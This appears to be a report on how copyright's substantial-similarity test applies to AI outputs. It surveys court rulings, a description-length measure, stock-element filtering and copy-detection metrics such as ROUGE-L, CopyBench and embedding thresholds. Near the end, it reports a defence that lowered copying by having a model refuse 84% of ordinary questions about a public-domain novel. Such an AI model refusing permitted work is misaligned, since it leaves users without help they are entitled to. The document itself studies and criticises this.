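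Output filters commonly compare an output with each reference work in turn and keep the highest score. If Sobel is right, such a filter could find only moderate resemblance to each of Mengert's 32 pictures and miss what the output takes from them as a group. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these outputs, but it would also block other artists who work in the same genre. Sobel also points out that image models are built to learn the resemblances that are hardest to analyse legally, which people can see but struggle to describe.

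### A summary

Summarising a novel means leaving out incidents, which moves the text up Hand's levels of abstraction. The most abstract summaries are plainly lawful. Awesome Capital's *OpenAI Must Face Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports OpenAI's example of summarising the final chapter of a mystery as "the butler did it". It is harder to decide how much detail a summary can contain before it takes expression.

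ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* covered the setting, prologue, main plot points and ending in fewer than 580 words. Judge Stein applied the "more discerning" observer test. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that he treated characters, plot and setting as protected, but not stock characters or abstract ideas. He said the ordinary observer test would have led to the same conclusion.

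Stein had earlier ruled, in *New York Times v. Microsoft*, that some AI-generated summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), he distinguished the two cases on the grounds that the news summaries restated material that copyright does not protect and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Condensing a text into new words can therefore be lawful for a news report but unlawful for a novel, because the novel's events are invented rather than factual.

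In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, the law professor Matthew Sag calls the ruling a "fundamental assault" on the distinction between idea and expression in fiction. Stein had compared ChatGPT's summaries with the books in two earlier cases, though he admitted that the summaries were less detailed. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* quotes Sag calling that admission an understatement, since one of the books was a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*. Sag also argues that the same reasoning would apply to countless plot summaries on Wikipedia, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*.

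The ruling decided less than Sag's criticism suggests, because Stein left infringement open and Wikipedia's editors could still rely on fair use. Sag is right, though, that 580 words can hold only a small part of a long novel. Stein also declined to consider the authors' other examples, most of which he called "significantly less detailed" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion to dismiss claim*, 2025). Those outputs might have shown where a summary becomes general enough to be safe. Mooney's levels wouldn't settle that either, because a detailed summary includes particular events as well as the broad plot.

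A month later Colleen McMahon, a judge on the same court, allowed news publishers to proceed with a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere substituted for their articles. Some of the outputs allegedly copied whole paragraphs verbatim, according to the law firm Miller Johnson (2025), though Cohere argued that it had only put facts into new sentences. Another firm, ECJ, reports that McMahon refused to set a threshold percentage of copied text, because even partial copying may infringe if it captures the heart of a work. Her decision is compatible with Stein's view of news, since the publishers alleged that Cohere had followed their phrasing and structure as well as their facts.

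*US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* (Whitford, 2026) reported in May that judges still required plaintiffs to make a plausible case of similarity in claims about AI outputs. No later ruling on summaries of novels seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In late October, OpenAI was still asking Stein to decide issues without a trial. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) and a brief supporting the authors from the Copyright Alliance (2026) both concentrate on fair use, so the next decision may give little guidance on how detailed a summary can be.

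### Measuring the advantage of having the original

In *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) replace the question of levels of abstraction with a calculation. They compare how much new material someone would need to produce the later work with access to the whole original and with access to only its unprotected elements. The difference measures how much the protected elements helped.

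They rejected several simpler measures. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, is easy to defeat by reshuffling or translating the text. Mutual information, a statistical measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, would require the probabilities of all the works that someone might have written, but a court has only two actual works. They also did not want to measure effort, because the Supreme Court has held that hard work alone is not enough for copyright.

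They chose description length, which is roughly the size of the shortest computer program that outputs a given text. Call the original x and the later work y. A program M that can read some material b for free has a cost of

cost(M, y | b) = |M| + ⌈log t⌉

where |M| is the length of the program in bits and t is the number of steps it takes to output y, or something close enough to count as y. The second term is there to discourage brute force. Without it, a very short program could gain an advantage by trying every possible text until one passed some check.

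Next, the two sides agree on background material that anyone may use:

bg = (noncopy(x), noncopy(y), context)

Here noncopy(x) and noncopy(y) are the unprotected parts of the two works, and the context is any other relevant material, such as books in the public domain. The plaintiff then writes the cheapest program she can, P, that outputs y from the background and the original. The defendant writes the cheapest program he can, R, that outputs y from the background alone. The *empirical derivation similarity* is the difference in cost:

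DerSimEmp(x, y, P, R | bg) = cost(R, y | bg) − cost(P, y | bg, x)

The *theoretical derivation similarity* assumes that both sides have found the cheapest programs possible. If LK(y | b) is the lowest cost of producing y from b, then

DerSim(x, y | bg) = LK(y | bg) − LK(y | bg, x)

The result is zero if the protected parts of x don't help produce y, and close to the full effort of writing y from scratch if y is an exact copy of x. No algorithm can compute the theoretical version in general, so Scheffler and colleagues recommend that courts use the empirical one.

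Suppose the page copied in output C has 300 words. Scheffler and colleagues cite an estimate of about 11.8 bits of information per English word, so the defendant's program needs roughly 3,500 bits to spell out the page. The plaintiff's program can copy the page from the novel using a short instruction that gives its position and length, so the difference is nearly 3,500 bits. For output A, the difference would be close to zero, because the premise is already in the background and the novel offers no further help.

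### The telephone directory case

Scheffler and colleagues apply the framework to *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the telephone directory case that Judge Wardlaw relied on. Rural, a local telephone company, published a directory of about 7,700 listings. Feist's directory covered a much larger area and had about 47,000 listings, of which 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Four of those were fictitious listings that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

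Rural's directory is x and Feist's is y. Almost all of Rural's text goes into noncopy(x), because the Court held that neither the facts nor their alphabetical arrangement was original. Scheffler and colleagues also put the fictitious listings in noncopy(x), since most courts treat invented facts as if they were real. The context is a list of every name, address and number in the state, and noncopy(y) is the list of counties that Feist covered.

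Each program must then specify which listings to take from the state list and which from Rural's, and put them in alphabetical order. Both need the same two lists of positions. They differ only in a small piece of code for combining the entries, with length c in the plaintiff's program and c′ in the defendant's. Everything else cancels out:

DerSim(x, y | bg) = c′ − c ≈ 0

The Supreme Court also found no infringement.

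### What someone has to decide first

The calculation gives the right answer in *Feist*, but the Court had already made the difficult decision that nearly all of Rural's directory was unprotected. After that decision, the original can give the plaintiff's program little advantage. In their treatment of *Baker v. Selden*, Scheffler and colleagues put the bookkeeping methods into the background and then assume that the rest of the author's text is little help. They acknowledge that courts must separate protected from unprotected elements before using the framework, which is meant to simplify only the comparison that follows.

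The dispute over output B is entirely about that separation. If the novel's events count as ideas, they go into the background, where both programs can use them without specifying them, and the difference is close to zero. If the events count as expression, they stay out of the background, the defendant has to specify them from scratch, and the difference is positive. The formula can't be used to decide between these classifications. It also doesn't set a threshold for too large a difference, which Scheffler and colleagues leave to the courts.

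The advantage of knowing the plot could also be hard to detect in long works. If B has 80,000 words, spelling it out takes nearly a million bits at the same rate, and both programs have to include almost all of them because the sentences are new. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that their measure works badly when both programs are long, and suggest that the plaintiff concede more material so that the claim covers only what she thinks the defendant took. The novelist could also ask the court to represent each book as a list of events, much as Scheffler and colleagues represent jewelled brooches as lists of stones, but that would mean choosing a level on Hand's ladder before the calculation started.

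Scheffler and colleagues report that their framework agrees with the courts in every case they examine, but the defendant won each of the cases they work through. These cases show that the measure can stay low when it should, without testing whether it rises enough when a court finds that someone copied a plot or a character.

Even so, the framework makes the disagreement easier to locate, because two people who get different results for B can compare their background material and see which scenes or traits only one of them treats as free to use.

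### When the user supplies only the idea

Lemley, a Stanford law professor who also co-wrote the study of memorised books, thinks generative AI strains the distinction between idea and expression. In his example, anyone may paint a comet over a beach at sunset, and each painter owns the brushwork, colours and composition of their version. Copyright rewards this expression because producing it used to be most of the work. Now a user can type the idea and an image generator will produce the expression. Language models also invent plots and characters, so even the more abstract kinds of expression can come from a machine.

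US law doesn't accept a machine as an author. The person who writes a prompt contributes mainly ideas, which copyright excludes, and the expression the machine produces has no human author. Lemley thinks the most plausible solution is to protect creativity in the prompt, and he supports a limited version of it. But the protection would be very thin, because it could cover neither the prompt's ideas nor what the machine added. The Copyright Office has been stricter. It refused to register a picture whose maker had revised the prompt more than 600 times and would not disclaim the parts made by AI.

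Similarity would also become poor evidence of copying. If two people each ask for an impressionist painting of penguins having a picnic on a beach, their pictures may look alike because they had the same idea and used the same model. Lemley concludes that courts would have to rely more on evidence that the defendant had seen the plaintiff's prompt.

Michael Murray, whom Lemley cites, rejects his starting point, arguing that generative AI is only a tool and that artists create in much the same way with or without it. Lemley replies that the technology does not work this way. Christa Laser's comparison with photography, which Lemley also cites, is harder to dismiss. A camera produces the whole image, but courts have protected photographs since the nineteenth century because of choices the photographer makes, such as the position of Miles Davis's fingers. On this view, the distinction between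 idea and expression still works, and a court should look for a user's specific choices in the finished picture. The comparison is convincing for someone who controls the result in detail, but much weaker for someone who types one sentence, because chance and the model then determine most of what appears.

The strain also matters less when the reference work is a novel that a person wrote. Lemley treats outputs that resemble existing works as a separate and less fundamental problem. He describes an early test in which ChatGPT produced little that resembled Harry Potter when asked for a story about children at a wizarding school. When given the novel's first paragraph, it continued almost word for word for several pages. Both outputs are compared with a human author's expression, so the ladder applies as before. It becomes much harder to apply when the reference library includes works made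 with AI, because the operator would first have to remove whatever the machine contributed, and a finished picture doesn't show which parts those are.

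## Stock elements: what nobody owns

Stories about an orphan at a school for wizards will probably share more than that premise. Readers expect a wise headmaster, a bully, a loyal friend and a secret about the dead parents. These elements are more specific than the premise, but no author can stop others from using them. A filter that counted them as copying would block output A, the lawful story, along with much of its genre.

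### Scènes à faire and merger

Lawyers call stock elements scènes à faire, French for "scenes to be done". Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Decision and Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a ruling on two authors' paranormal romances, defined them as sequences of events that necessarily result from the choice of a setting or situation. Her examples from earlier cases include drunks, vermin and derelict cars in works about police in the South Bronx, double lives in works about superheroes, and, in a work about an egg with a personality, the egg sitting in a refrigerator and being in danger of being scrambled. She treated tropes, meaning recurrent scenes or motifs, the same way, although a motif can recur without necessarily resulting from a setting or situation.

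Under the definition of merger in *The Filtration Problem in Copyright's 'Substantial Similarity' Infringement Test* (Sprigman and Hedrick, 2019), expression merges with an idea when it is the only way, or one of only a few ways, to express that idea. The paper cites a 1967 case in which the court feared that someone could copyright a handful of wordings and leave nobody else a way to state the same content.

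Anyone can use an idea because it is too general to own, and anyone can use a fact, even a specific one, because no author created it. A stock scene may be specific and invented, but it is free to use because it is expected in its genre. Merged wording may be new, but others have no real alternative for expressing the same idea. A program would need different evidence for each: for ideas, a chosen level of generality; for facts, a record of what is true; for stock scenes, knowledge of other works; and for merged wording, an estimate of how many other wordings exist.

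In copyright law, "facts" can include claims that a fact-checker would reject. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* describes a 2020 dispute over the musical *Jersey Boys*, in which a ghostwriter's widow claimed that the show had copied the autobiography he wrote for Tommy DeVito, a member of the Four Seasons. The book was presented as a complete and truthful chronicle, and the Ninth Circuit treats anything an author presents as fact as if it were true. A program would therefore have to check how the author described the book as well as whether the events happened.

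### What the court removed from the *Top Gun* article

In *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corporation*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) went through the extrinsic test's categories one at a time. The table lists some of the similarities the journalist's heirs alleged, the court's reason for setting each aside, and the article's treatment of the same matter.

| Category | Alleged similarity | Why it did not count | The article's own expression, absent from the film |
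|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | An F-14's wings move to allow a short take-off | The F-14 is a real aircraft with movable wings | The open wings compared to an eagle's |
| Characters | Confident, joking, competitive pilots | The traits are too general | Trainees so busy discussing a flight that they ignore the women dancing in front of them |
| Dialogue | The phrase "fight's on" | Real pilots say it | None named |
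| Theme | Nostalgia for a simpler time | It is an idea | The base at night compared to an old film set |
| Setting | San Diego's desert, beaches and ocean | The real school was there | The base compared to a small desert town of the 1950s |
| Pace | Scenes in the air alternate with scenes on the ground | Pilots in training really do divide their time this way | None named |

The court also found the article's structure innovative. The article keeps interrupting the pilots' story with history and description, while the film tells its story almost entirely in chronological order. Nearly everything the court removed was a fact or a general idea rather than a stock scene.

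Removing the facts took outside knowledge. The heirs' expert, the screenwriter Henry Bean, found the two works substantially similar, but he also said there was "maybe nothing" unprotectable in the article. The trial judge excluded Bean's report because Bean had not filtered out unprotectable elements, and the appeals court upheld the exclusion. Much of the report dealt with real details, such as a brass bell in a bar near the school. Paramount's expert, a former instructor at the school, had the narrower task of judging whether the article described it accurately. A program that compared the two works without information about which details were real would also fail to filter them out.

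### Thirty-eight tropes

In *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney*, the case about paranormal romances, the unprotected material consisted mostly of stock elements. Lynne Freeman wrote six drafts of a novel she never published. Her former agent also represented Tracy Wolff, whose *Crave* series became a bestseller. Judge McMahon assumed that Wolff had access to the drafts and read all the books and drafts, about 6,000 pages.

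McMahon does not usually read such fiction, so she let experts tell her which elements are common in it, but not whether the two authors' works were similar. Both sides' experts agreed on 14 tropes, including a heroine who believes she is ordinary, powers she never knew she had, a school full of supernatural creatures, lost parents and a love triangle. The defendants' expert added 24 more, which Freeman's expert did not dispute. Some are quite specific, such as two brothers competing for the heroine, or a character trapped in another dimension.

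The remaining details differed. Freeman's heroine is part witch, part shapeshifter and part demon, and attends a public high school in Anchorage. Her boyfriend's family is hunting for cursed objects that Captain Cook brought to Alaska. Wolff's heroine lives in a castle among vampires and dragons and turns out to be the first gargoyle born in a thousand years. Freeman's story spans about two months, and Wolff's about a year. According to Bricker's *Copyright Infringement and Substantial Similarity*, McMahon found that the themes were tropes, that nobody can own Alaska or a high school as a setting, and that the plots resembled each other only tangentially.

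Freeman listed hundreds of similarities. McMahon gave the lists little weight, because scattered likenesses don't show that two works are similar overall. A program that counts matching elements produces the same kind of list, and its count will tend to rise with the length of the works, whether or not anybody copied.

An earlier judge thought the similarities were strong enough to suggest copying, though a second judge left that question to a jury. Neither view conflicts with McMahon's ruling, because unprotected material can still be evidence of copying. Loeb & Loeb report that McMahon later ordered Freeman to pay the defendants' legal fees, partly for bad faith and partly because the claim rested almost entirely on unprotectable elements. Freeman has appealed.

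### When ordinary parts make an original whole

Freeman's expert made a better argument than the lists when she said that few romantasy novels (romances with a fantasy setting) contain all the tropes that Freeman's did. Copyright can protect an original selection and arrangement of parts that nobody owns, so an unusual combination might be protected even if every trope in it is common.

But rarity alone is too weak a test. Suppose each of the 38 tropes appears in half of all such novels, independently of the others. The chance that one novel contains all of them is 1 in 2³⁸, or about 1 in 275 billion. Any other exact pattern, such as the first 19 tropes and none of the rest, is just as improbable. Real tropes tend to occur together, so the true odds would be less extreme, but almost any long book will still contain a combination that no other book has.

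Miller explained that the elements must be numerous enough, and their selection and arrangement original enough, to amount to an original work, so a rare combination is not enough by itself. The defendant's work must also share a particular, coherent pattern. The heirs proposed patterns such as pilots who are fierce but playful, or beautiful flying that suddenly turns violent. The court said these were still ideas, even in combination.

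Miller didn't regard this as an exception to filtration. A plot is a combination of events that nobody owns individually, so a court that ignored every unprotected event could not see the plot. The court therefore has to consider the events as parts of a pattern, without counting each one as a separate similarity.

A simple filter would get this wrong. Suppose a novel x consists of eight stock events in an unusual order, a second story y repeats all eight in the same order, and S is the set of stock events. The filter deletes S from both stories and compares what is left:

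x ∖ S = ∅ and y ∖ S = ∅

Nothing remains, so the filter finds no similarity, even though y puts the eight events in the same order, one of 8! = 40,320 possible orders. A better program would keep the events and compare their order and connections. It would also have to discount any order that the premise requires, since a pupil can't be expelled from a school before arriving there.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Kozinski, Toberoff and colleagues (2026) complain on the heirs' behalf that the Ninth Circuit's judges lose sight of the whole in the same way. That danger is real but hard to see in this case, because Miller considered the combination separately and found no shared pattern. Freeman also lost under the more holistic test that the heirs prefer. *Shosh Yonay, et al., Petitioners v. Paramount Pictures Corporation* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's docket page for the case, lists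 the petition for the justices' conference on 4 December and shows no outcome yet.

Even an original arrangement may receive little protection. IP Update describes a 2021 case about floor plans for suburban houses. The Seventh Circuit held that most of the arrangements, such as a dining room near the kitchen, were standard, so only a virtually identical plan would infringe.

The final comparison must also exclude the elements that were filtered out. Sprigman and Hedrick imagine two blues songs with similar walking bass lines, which are very common in blues. A judge can tell jurors to disregard the bass, but they would have to "un-hear" it while comparing everything else. A program that stores each song as separate parts can easily delete the bass line. This is harder if the program reduces each song to a single list of numbers, as many modern similarity measures do, because the bass line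 then has no separate entry to delete.

### Finding stock elements by frequency

*Freeman* required two experts for one genre. A developer would need similar lists of stock elements for every kind of story, picture and song, and would have to keep them up to date. Since stock elements are common, a program might instead find them by counting how often elements appear across works, and a generative model has already been trained on an enormous number of works.

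*Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a generative model to judge how generic an element is. Such models tend to reproduce patterns that appear often in their training data. If the data reflect the culture fairly, an element the model readily produces is probably generic and deserves little protection, while one it rarely produces is more likely to be original.

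They illustrate the idea with several small experiments. In one, they trained an image model from scratch on 10,000 pictures, each containing either two or ten circles, and used it to generate 1,000 more. Some of the new pictures contained other numbers of circles, but two and ten were still the most common. In another, they hid part of a picture and used Stable Diffusion, a public image model, to fill the gap. It replaced a dog on a bench with an empty bench. It also replaced the apple in René Magritte's *The Son of Man* with a man's face, usually even when the prompt named the painting. These results fit the law, because empty benches and faces are generic, while an apple floating in front of a face is not.

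They also gave GPT-2, an early language model, the beginnings of idioms. After "put words in someone's", it gave "mouth" a probability of 0.74. After "play it by", its most likely word was "yourself", at 0.37, rather than "ear". Nobody owns either idiom, but on this measure the second would look more original than the first. A low probability can therefore simply mean that the model failed to learn something common. There was a related problem in the circles example, where the model produced numbers of circles that never occurred in its training data. Its outputs are only a rough guide to how often something appears in that data.

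None of these experiments compares a model's estimates with court decisions. They show that models favour common patterns, which the proposal requires, but not that the proposal identifies the elements the law leaves free for anyone to use.

### Steering outputs towards the typical

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, turn the idea into a formula. The originality of a work c is its average distance from other works of the same kind:

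Originality(c | x) = E[d(c, y)], where y is drawn from P(y | x)

Here x is a description that sets the basis for comparison, such as "a mouse", P(y | x) is the distribution of works that fit it, and d is a distance. Nobody knows the true distribution, so they draw n samples y₁, …, yₙ from an image model, using x as the prompt, and take the average:

Estimated originality = (1/n) × [d(c, y₁) + … + d(c, yₙ)]

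The distance d is calculated using CLIP, a program that converts each picture into a list of numbers. It equals one minus the cosine of the angle between the two pictures' lists, so it is small when CLIP represents the pictures similarly.

The test of the estimate used one picture of Mario, the video game character, and one of Winnie the Pooh, with 40 samples for each of five prompts per character. Both pictures tended to score higher than the model's typical outputs, especially when the prompt was vague. Mario is far from the average "mustachioed character" but much closer to the average plump, mustachioed character in a red hat and blue overalls, because that prompt already contains much of his design.

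Genericization uses the same calculation to choose an output. The system generates several pictures, works out each one's average distance from the others, and gives the user the one with the lowest average. Suppose the distance between pictures 1 and 2 is 0.2, between 1 and 3 is 0.6, and between 2 and 3 is 0.5. The averages are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.55, so the user receives picture 2.

The method doesn't work by itself if the user types "Mario", because most of the pictures may then show him. Chiba-Okabe and Su therefore combined it with an existing defence, in which a language model rewrites the prompt and the image model receives a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid. Their system, PREGen, writes 20 varied prompts, makes a picture from each and keeps the most typical one. They tested it on 50 well-known characters with three image models, and used GPT-4o to detect whether the character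 appeared. The table gives the lowest and highest average result among the three models.

| Measure | No defence | Existing defence | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters detected out of 50, prompt gives the name | 28.0–41.3 | 1.3–6.7 | 0.3–3.3 |
| Characters detected out of 50, prompt gives a description | 13.3–13.7 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.0–1.0 |
| Match with the user's prompt, name | 0.67–0.76 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.41–0.50 |
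| Match with the user's prompt, description | 0.63–0.83 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.61–0.69 |

When the prompt gave the name, PREGen at least halved the number of characters that the existing defence let through. But the existing defence had already removed most of the characters, and it relies partly on a negative prompt containing the character's name and five associated keywords, not on frequency. Chiba-Okabe and Su assumed that something would supply the right name, citing evidence that a language model usually can. Supplying the name is feasible for Mario but much harder for an unknown illustrator's character. The detector only recognises characters and doesn't judge whether a picture infringes.

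PREGen also has drawbacks. It discards 19 of every 20 pictures, and the one it keeps matches the user's request less closely than a picture from the existing defence. It preserved general traits, such as being a cartoon mouse, about as well as the existing defence or better, but it lost more of the finer details, some of which a user could lawfully have asked for.

### Where frequency and the law come apart

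Every estimate of frequency depends on a reference class, the group of works in which the program counts an element. An egg in a refrigerator is rare in fiction as a whole but an obvious scene for a story about an egg. There may be too few such stories to count, but a court can still recognise the scene as stock because it follows from the premise. In the formula, x sets the reference class, so whoever writes x can make the same work look original or ordinary.

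A much-imitated original causes a different error. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that the prompt "an Italian plumber" mostly produced pictures resembling Mario. Compared with those pictures, Mario looked less original than the model's typical output, so choosing the most generic picture could make copying more likely. They acknowledge this problem, and PREGen varies its prompts partly to avoid it. But rewriting a prompt doesn't always remove the association. One rewritten prompt meant to avoid Mario still described a plumber in a red hat with a white "M".

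Text has the same problem. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, so a test that treated high probability as a sign of stock material would classify Rowling's own sentences as generic. Hacohen and colleagues reply that developers may need to remove duplicates and pirated copies from the training data. That would help with repeated text, but not with thousands of imitations that use different words. They also point out that a model trained on many derivatives of a work can produce an infringing derivative without having seen the original.

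The dates of the works being counted also matter. Hacohen and colleagues recommend updating the data to follow changes in culture, and Chiba-Okabe and Su argue that copyright law gives less protection to elements that have become widespread. That argument is plausible for a phrase that has become a cliché, but less so for a character who is widespread because people copied him, since his author would lose protection by being popular. Counting only works that appeared before the reference work would avoid this problem, but it would require a dated library and a separate count for each publication date.

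A rare element may still be free to use. Few books mention the brass bell in the pilots' bar, but the bell is real, so any writer may mention it. Wording that merges with its idea can also be rare, if hardly anyone has needed to express that idea. A frequency score can't identify either case, so a program would need separate checks for facts and for merger.

Hacohen and colleagues offer genericity scores as evidence for courts, not as a way to settle infringement, and they reject rigid technical tests. A judge could weigh a score against an expert's explanation, but a filter has to act on the score before anyone reviews the case. It would be more cautious to have a model propose likely tropes and people who know the genre confirm them, much as the experts did in *Freeman*.

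### Output A

Suppose output A is about an orphaned girl raised by her aunt. She learns she has magical powers, goes to a school for wizards, makes friends and defeats a villain. The Harry Potter novel contains all of this in some form, and most of it is on the experts' lists. The experts compiled those lists for young adult fantasy and romance, so someone would have to confirm that the lists also suit children's fiction. If they do, a filter that removes the tropes leaves no similarity, because A has its own characters, scenes and wording. A check on arrangement should also let A through, because the order of these few events is conventional.

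A frequency test is less dependable because the developer's choice of prompt can decide the result. If the program compares the premise with samples from the prompt "a story about an orphan", few will involve a school for wizards, and the premise will look original. If the prompt is "a story about an orphan at a school for wizards", every sample will share the premise, and it will look generic.

Genericization could even bring the output closer to a protected work. If the model's idea of a wizard school draws heavily on Harry Potter, the most typical of 20 drafts may be closer to Harry Potter than the others. If one draft is set in a sunken lighthouse where the teachers are retired ghosts, the system will probably discard it for being too far from the average, even though it takes the least from Harry Potter.

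## Measured overlap as a substitute for similarity

A program that compares an output with the protected work itself does not have to guess what a typical story in the genre looks like. Programs usually make this comparison using a proxy, a measurable quantity that replaces the legal question. The common proxies are the number of shared words, the similarity between numerical summaries of content, and the presence of names from a list. A computer can calculate these quickly, but none accounts for which parts of a work copyright protects.

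### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "a school for wizards" is a 4-gram. The simplest tests report what share of an output's n-grams also occur in the reference work, or how long the longest shared run is. ROUGE-L, originally a way to grade automatic summaries, allows gaps. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them, and divides its length by the length of the reference passage:

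ROUGE-L = (words in the longest common sequence) ÷ (words in the reference passage)

The table applies two of these tests to invented sentences.

| Reference | Output | Five-word runs shared | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old clockmaker hid the stolen letter inside the last clock he ever built. | In his final timepiece, the elderly craftsman concealed the note he had stolen. | 0 of 9 | 3 ÷ 14 = 0.21 |
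| Once upon a time, in a land far away, there lived a lonely dragon. | Once upon a time, in a land far away, there lived a greedy baker. | 8 of 10 | 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86 |

The first output keeps the whole incident, but the longest sequence it shares with the reference is "the", "the", "he". The second output uses a fairy-tale opening that nobody owns and scores four times as high.

Requiring longer runs of matching words excludes most stock phrases. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) compared stories by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a large collection of existing text. About 99% of the five-word runs in the stories also appeared in the collection, but only 17% of the eleven-word runs did.

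Adding up many short matches can exaggerate copying. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book falls inside runs of at least five words that a model also produced. Two unrelated books overlapped by 0.9% on average, but the figure rose to 11.1% between a book and a model's many attempts at passages from a different book. Cooper objects that five words is too short to show memorisation. For 24 of the study's 243 combinations of book and model, measured coverage was 20–51% of the book, although no single output shared more than 20 consecutive words with the passage it was meant to reproduce.

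Subtracting phrases that also appear in the prompt doesn't remove every false match. In an example Cooper invented, a prompt mentions Frodo, Sam and a trip to the marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". The same eight-word sequence appears in an imaginary book, but no five consecutive words of it appear in the prompt.

### When literal and non-literal copying come apart

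*COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with the same lead author as *ParaPO*, measured the copying of words separately from the copying of plot and character. To test literal copying, the study gave a model 200 words from one of 16 novels and compared the model's continuation with the novel's next 50 words. A ROUGE-L score above 0.8 counted as a copy.

The test for non-literal copying used study-guide summaries of 118 novels. GPT-4 extracted about 20 important events and the characters' names from each summary. The model being tested then had to write an original story that began with one of the early events. Another language model checked which of the listed events appeared in the story, and a program searched the story for the names. The story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it used more than three names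 that the prompt hadn't supplied.

The table shows how often each kind of copying occurred, along with a score out of 100 for answering factual questions about the books.

| Model | Literal | Events | Characters | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B with n-gram blocking | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
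| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 36.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 41.9 |

N-gram blocking, which stops a model from completing any run of n words found in a protected book, nearly eliminated literal copying in Llama 3 70B but hardly affected the copying of events and characters. This makes sense because a model can replace a word every so often without changing what happens in the story. Instructing the model not to copy did little to reduce any of the three kinds of copying.

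One kind of copying can also fall while the other rises. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its stories copied events more than twice as often. A developer who tracked only word overlap would have recorded the change as an improvement.

Training can reduce non-literal copying, however. Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, did much less of every kind of copying than the base model, but it also answered fewer factual questions correctly. Meta has not published the training data, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training caused the difference.

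CopyBench's measures of plot and character are approximate. When people checked the event detector, about a third of the events it had reported were not in the stories. The name search was much more accurate, but it would miss every character in output B, the retelling that renames them all. The researchers also did not remove stock events from the lists. In the list for *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the start of a trial counts as much as a quite distinctive event, a boy destroying a neighbour's camellias because she insulted his father.

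The threshold of 0.8 is also a choice. *ParaPO* counts a passage as copied above 0.5, and *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a ROUGE threshold of 0.4 in a set of six overlap measures. Liu and colleagues mention a benchmark that used 160 characters. None of these numbers comes from US copyright law.

### Comparing content with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text or picture, such as the list CLIP produces for an image. Programs usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when the content is similar. Because the score doesn't depend on exact wording, it might detect the clockmaker paraphrase.

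Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, chose a threshold by comparing passages from unrelated books. Their cosines averaged about 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.095. The researchers set the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average:

0.33 + 3.09 × 0.095 ≈ 0.62

No more than 0.4% of the unrelated pairs scored above the threshold. But the threshold only separates passages with related content from unrelated ones, and anyone may write about the events of a novel. Alshehyari and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a harmless summary from a detailed retelling. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model as a judge instead, partly for this reason.

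To test defences against copying, Alshehyari and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on five public-domain novels, as stand-ins for protected ones, until it had memorised much of their text. They then asked it 200 questions about events in the novels. Only 10 answers (5%) exceeded the embedding threshold. Three people also read 50 of the answers, and in 48% of those, at least two readers found that the model had reproduced distinctive content beyond a high-level summary. The readers were two language-technology researchers and a law student, so their verdicts are not legal findings, but the gap suggests that the embedding test missed most of what an attentive reader would notice.

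One defence trained the model to prefer refusing over copying text. In the literal test, the average share of a passage that the model reproduced in long verbatim runs fell from 26.3% to 0.2%, but the number of answers over the embedding threshold hardly changed, from 10 to 11. Readers flagged 32% of answers instead of 48%, but they also found the answers much less coherent because the model often repeated itself. The drop in flagged answers may therefore be due more to garbled writing than to originality. In a second model, Mistral 7B, the same training reduced verbatim copying from 14.1% to 5.5%, while the number of answers over the threshold went from 23 to 22.

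Another defence monitored the model's internal activity for signs that it was about to draw on one of the books. It reduced the number of answers over the threshold to one, mainly by refusing 84% of the questions. That many refusals would make the model nearly useless for discussing *Dracula*.

These experiments used small models, so the rates may not apply to larger ones. But the problem with the embedding threshold comes from how the researchers set it, so it doesn't depend on the model's size.

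### What Copyright Detective measures

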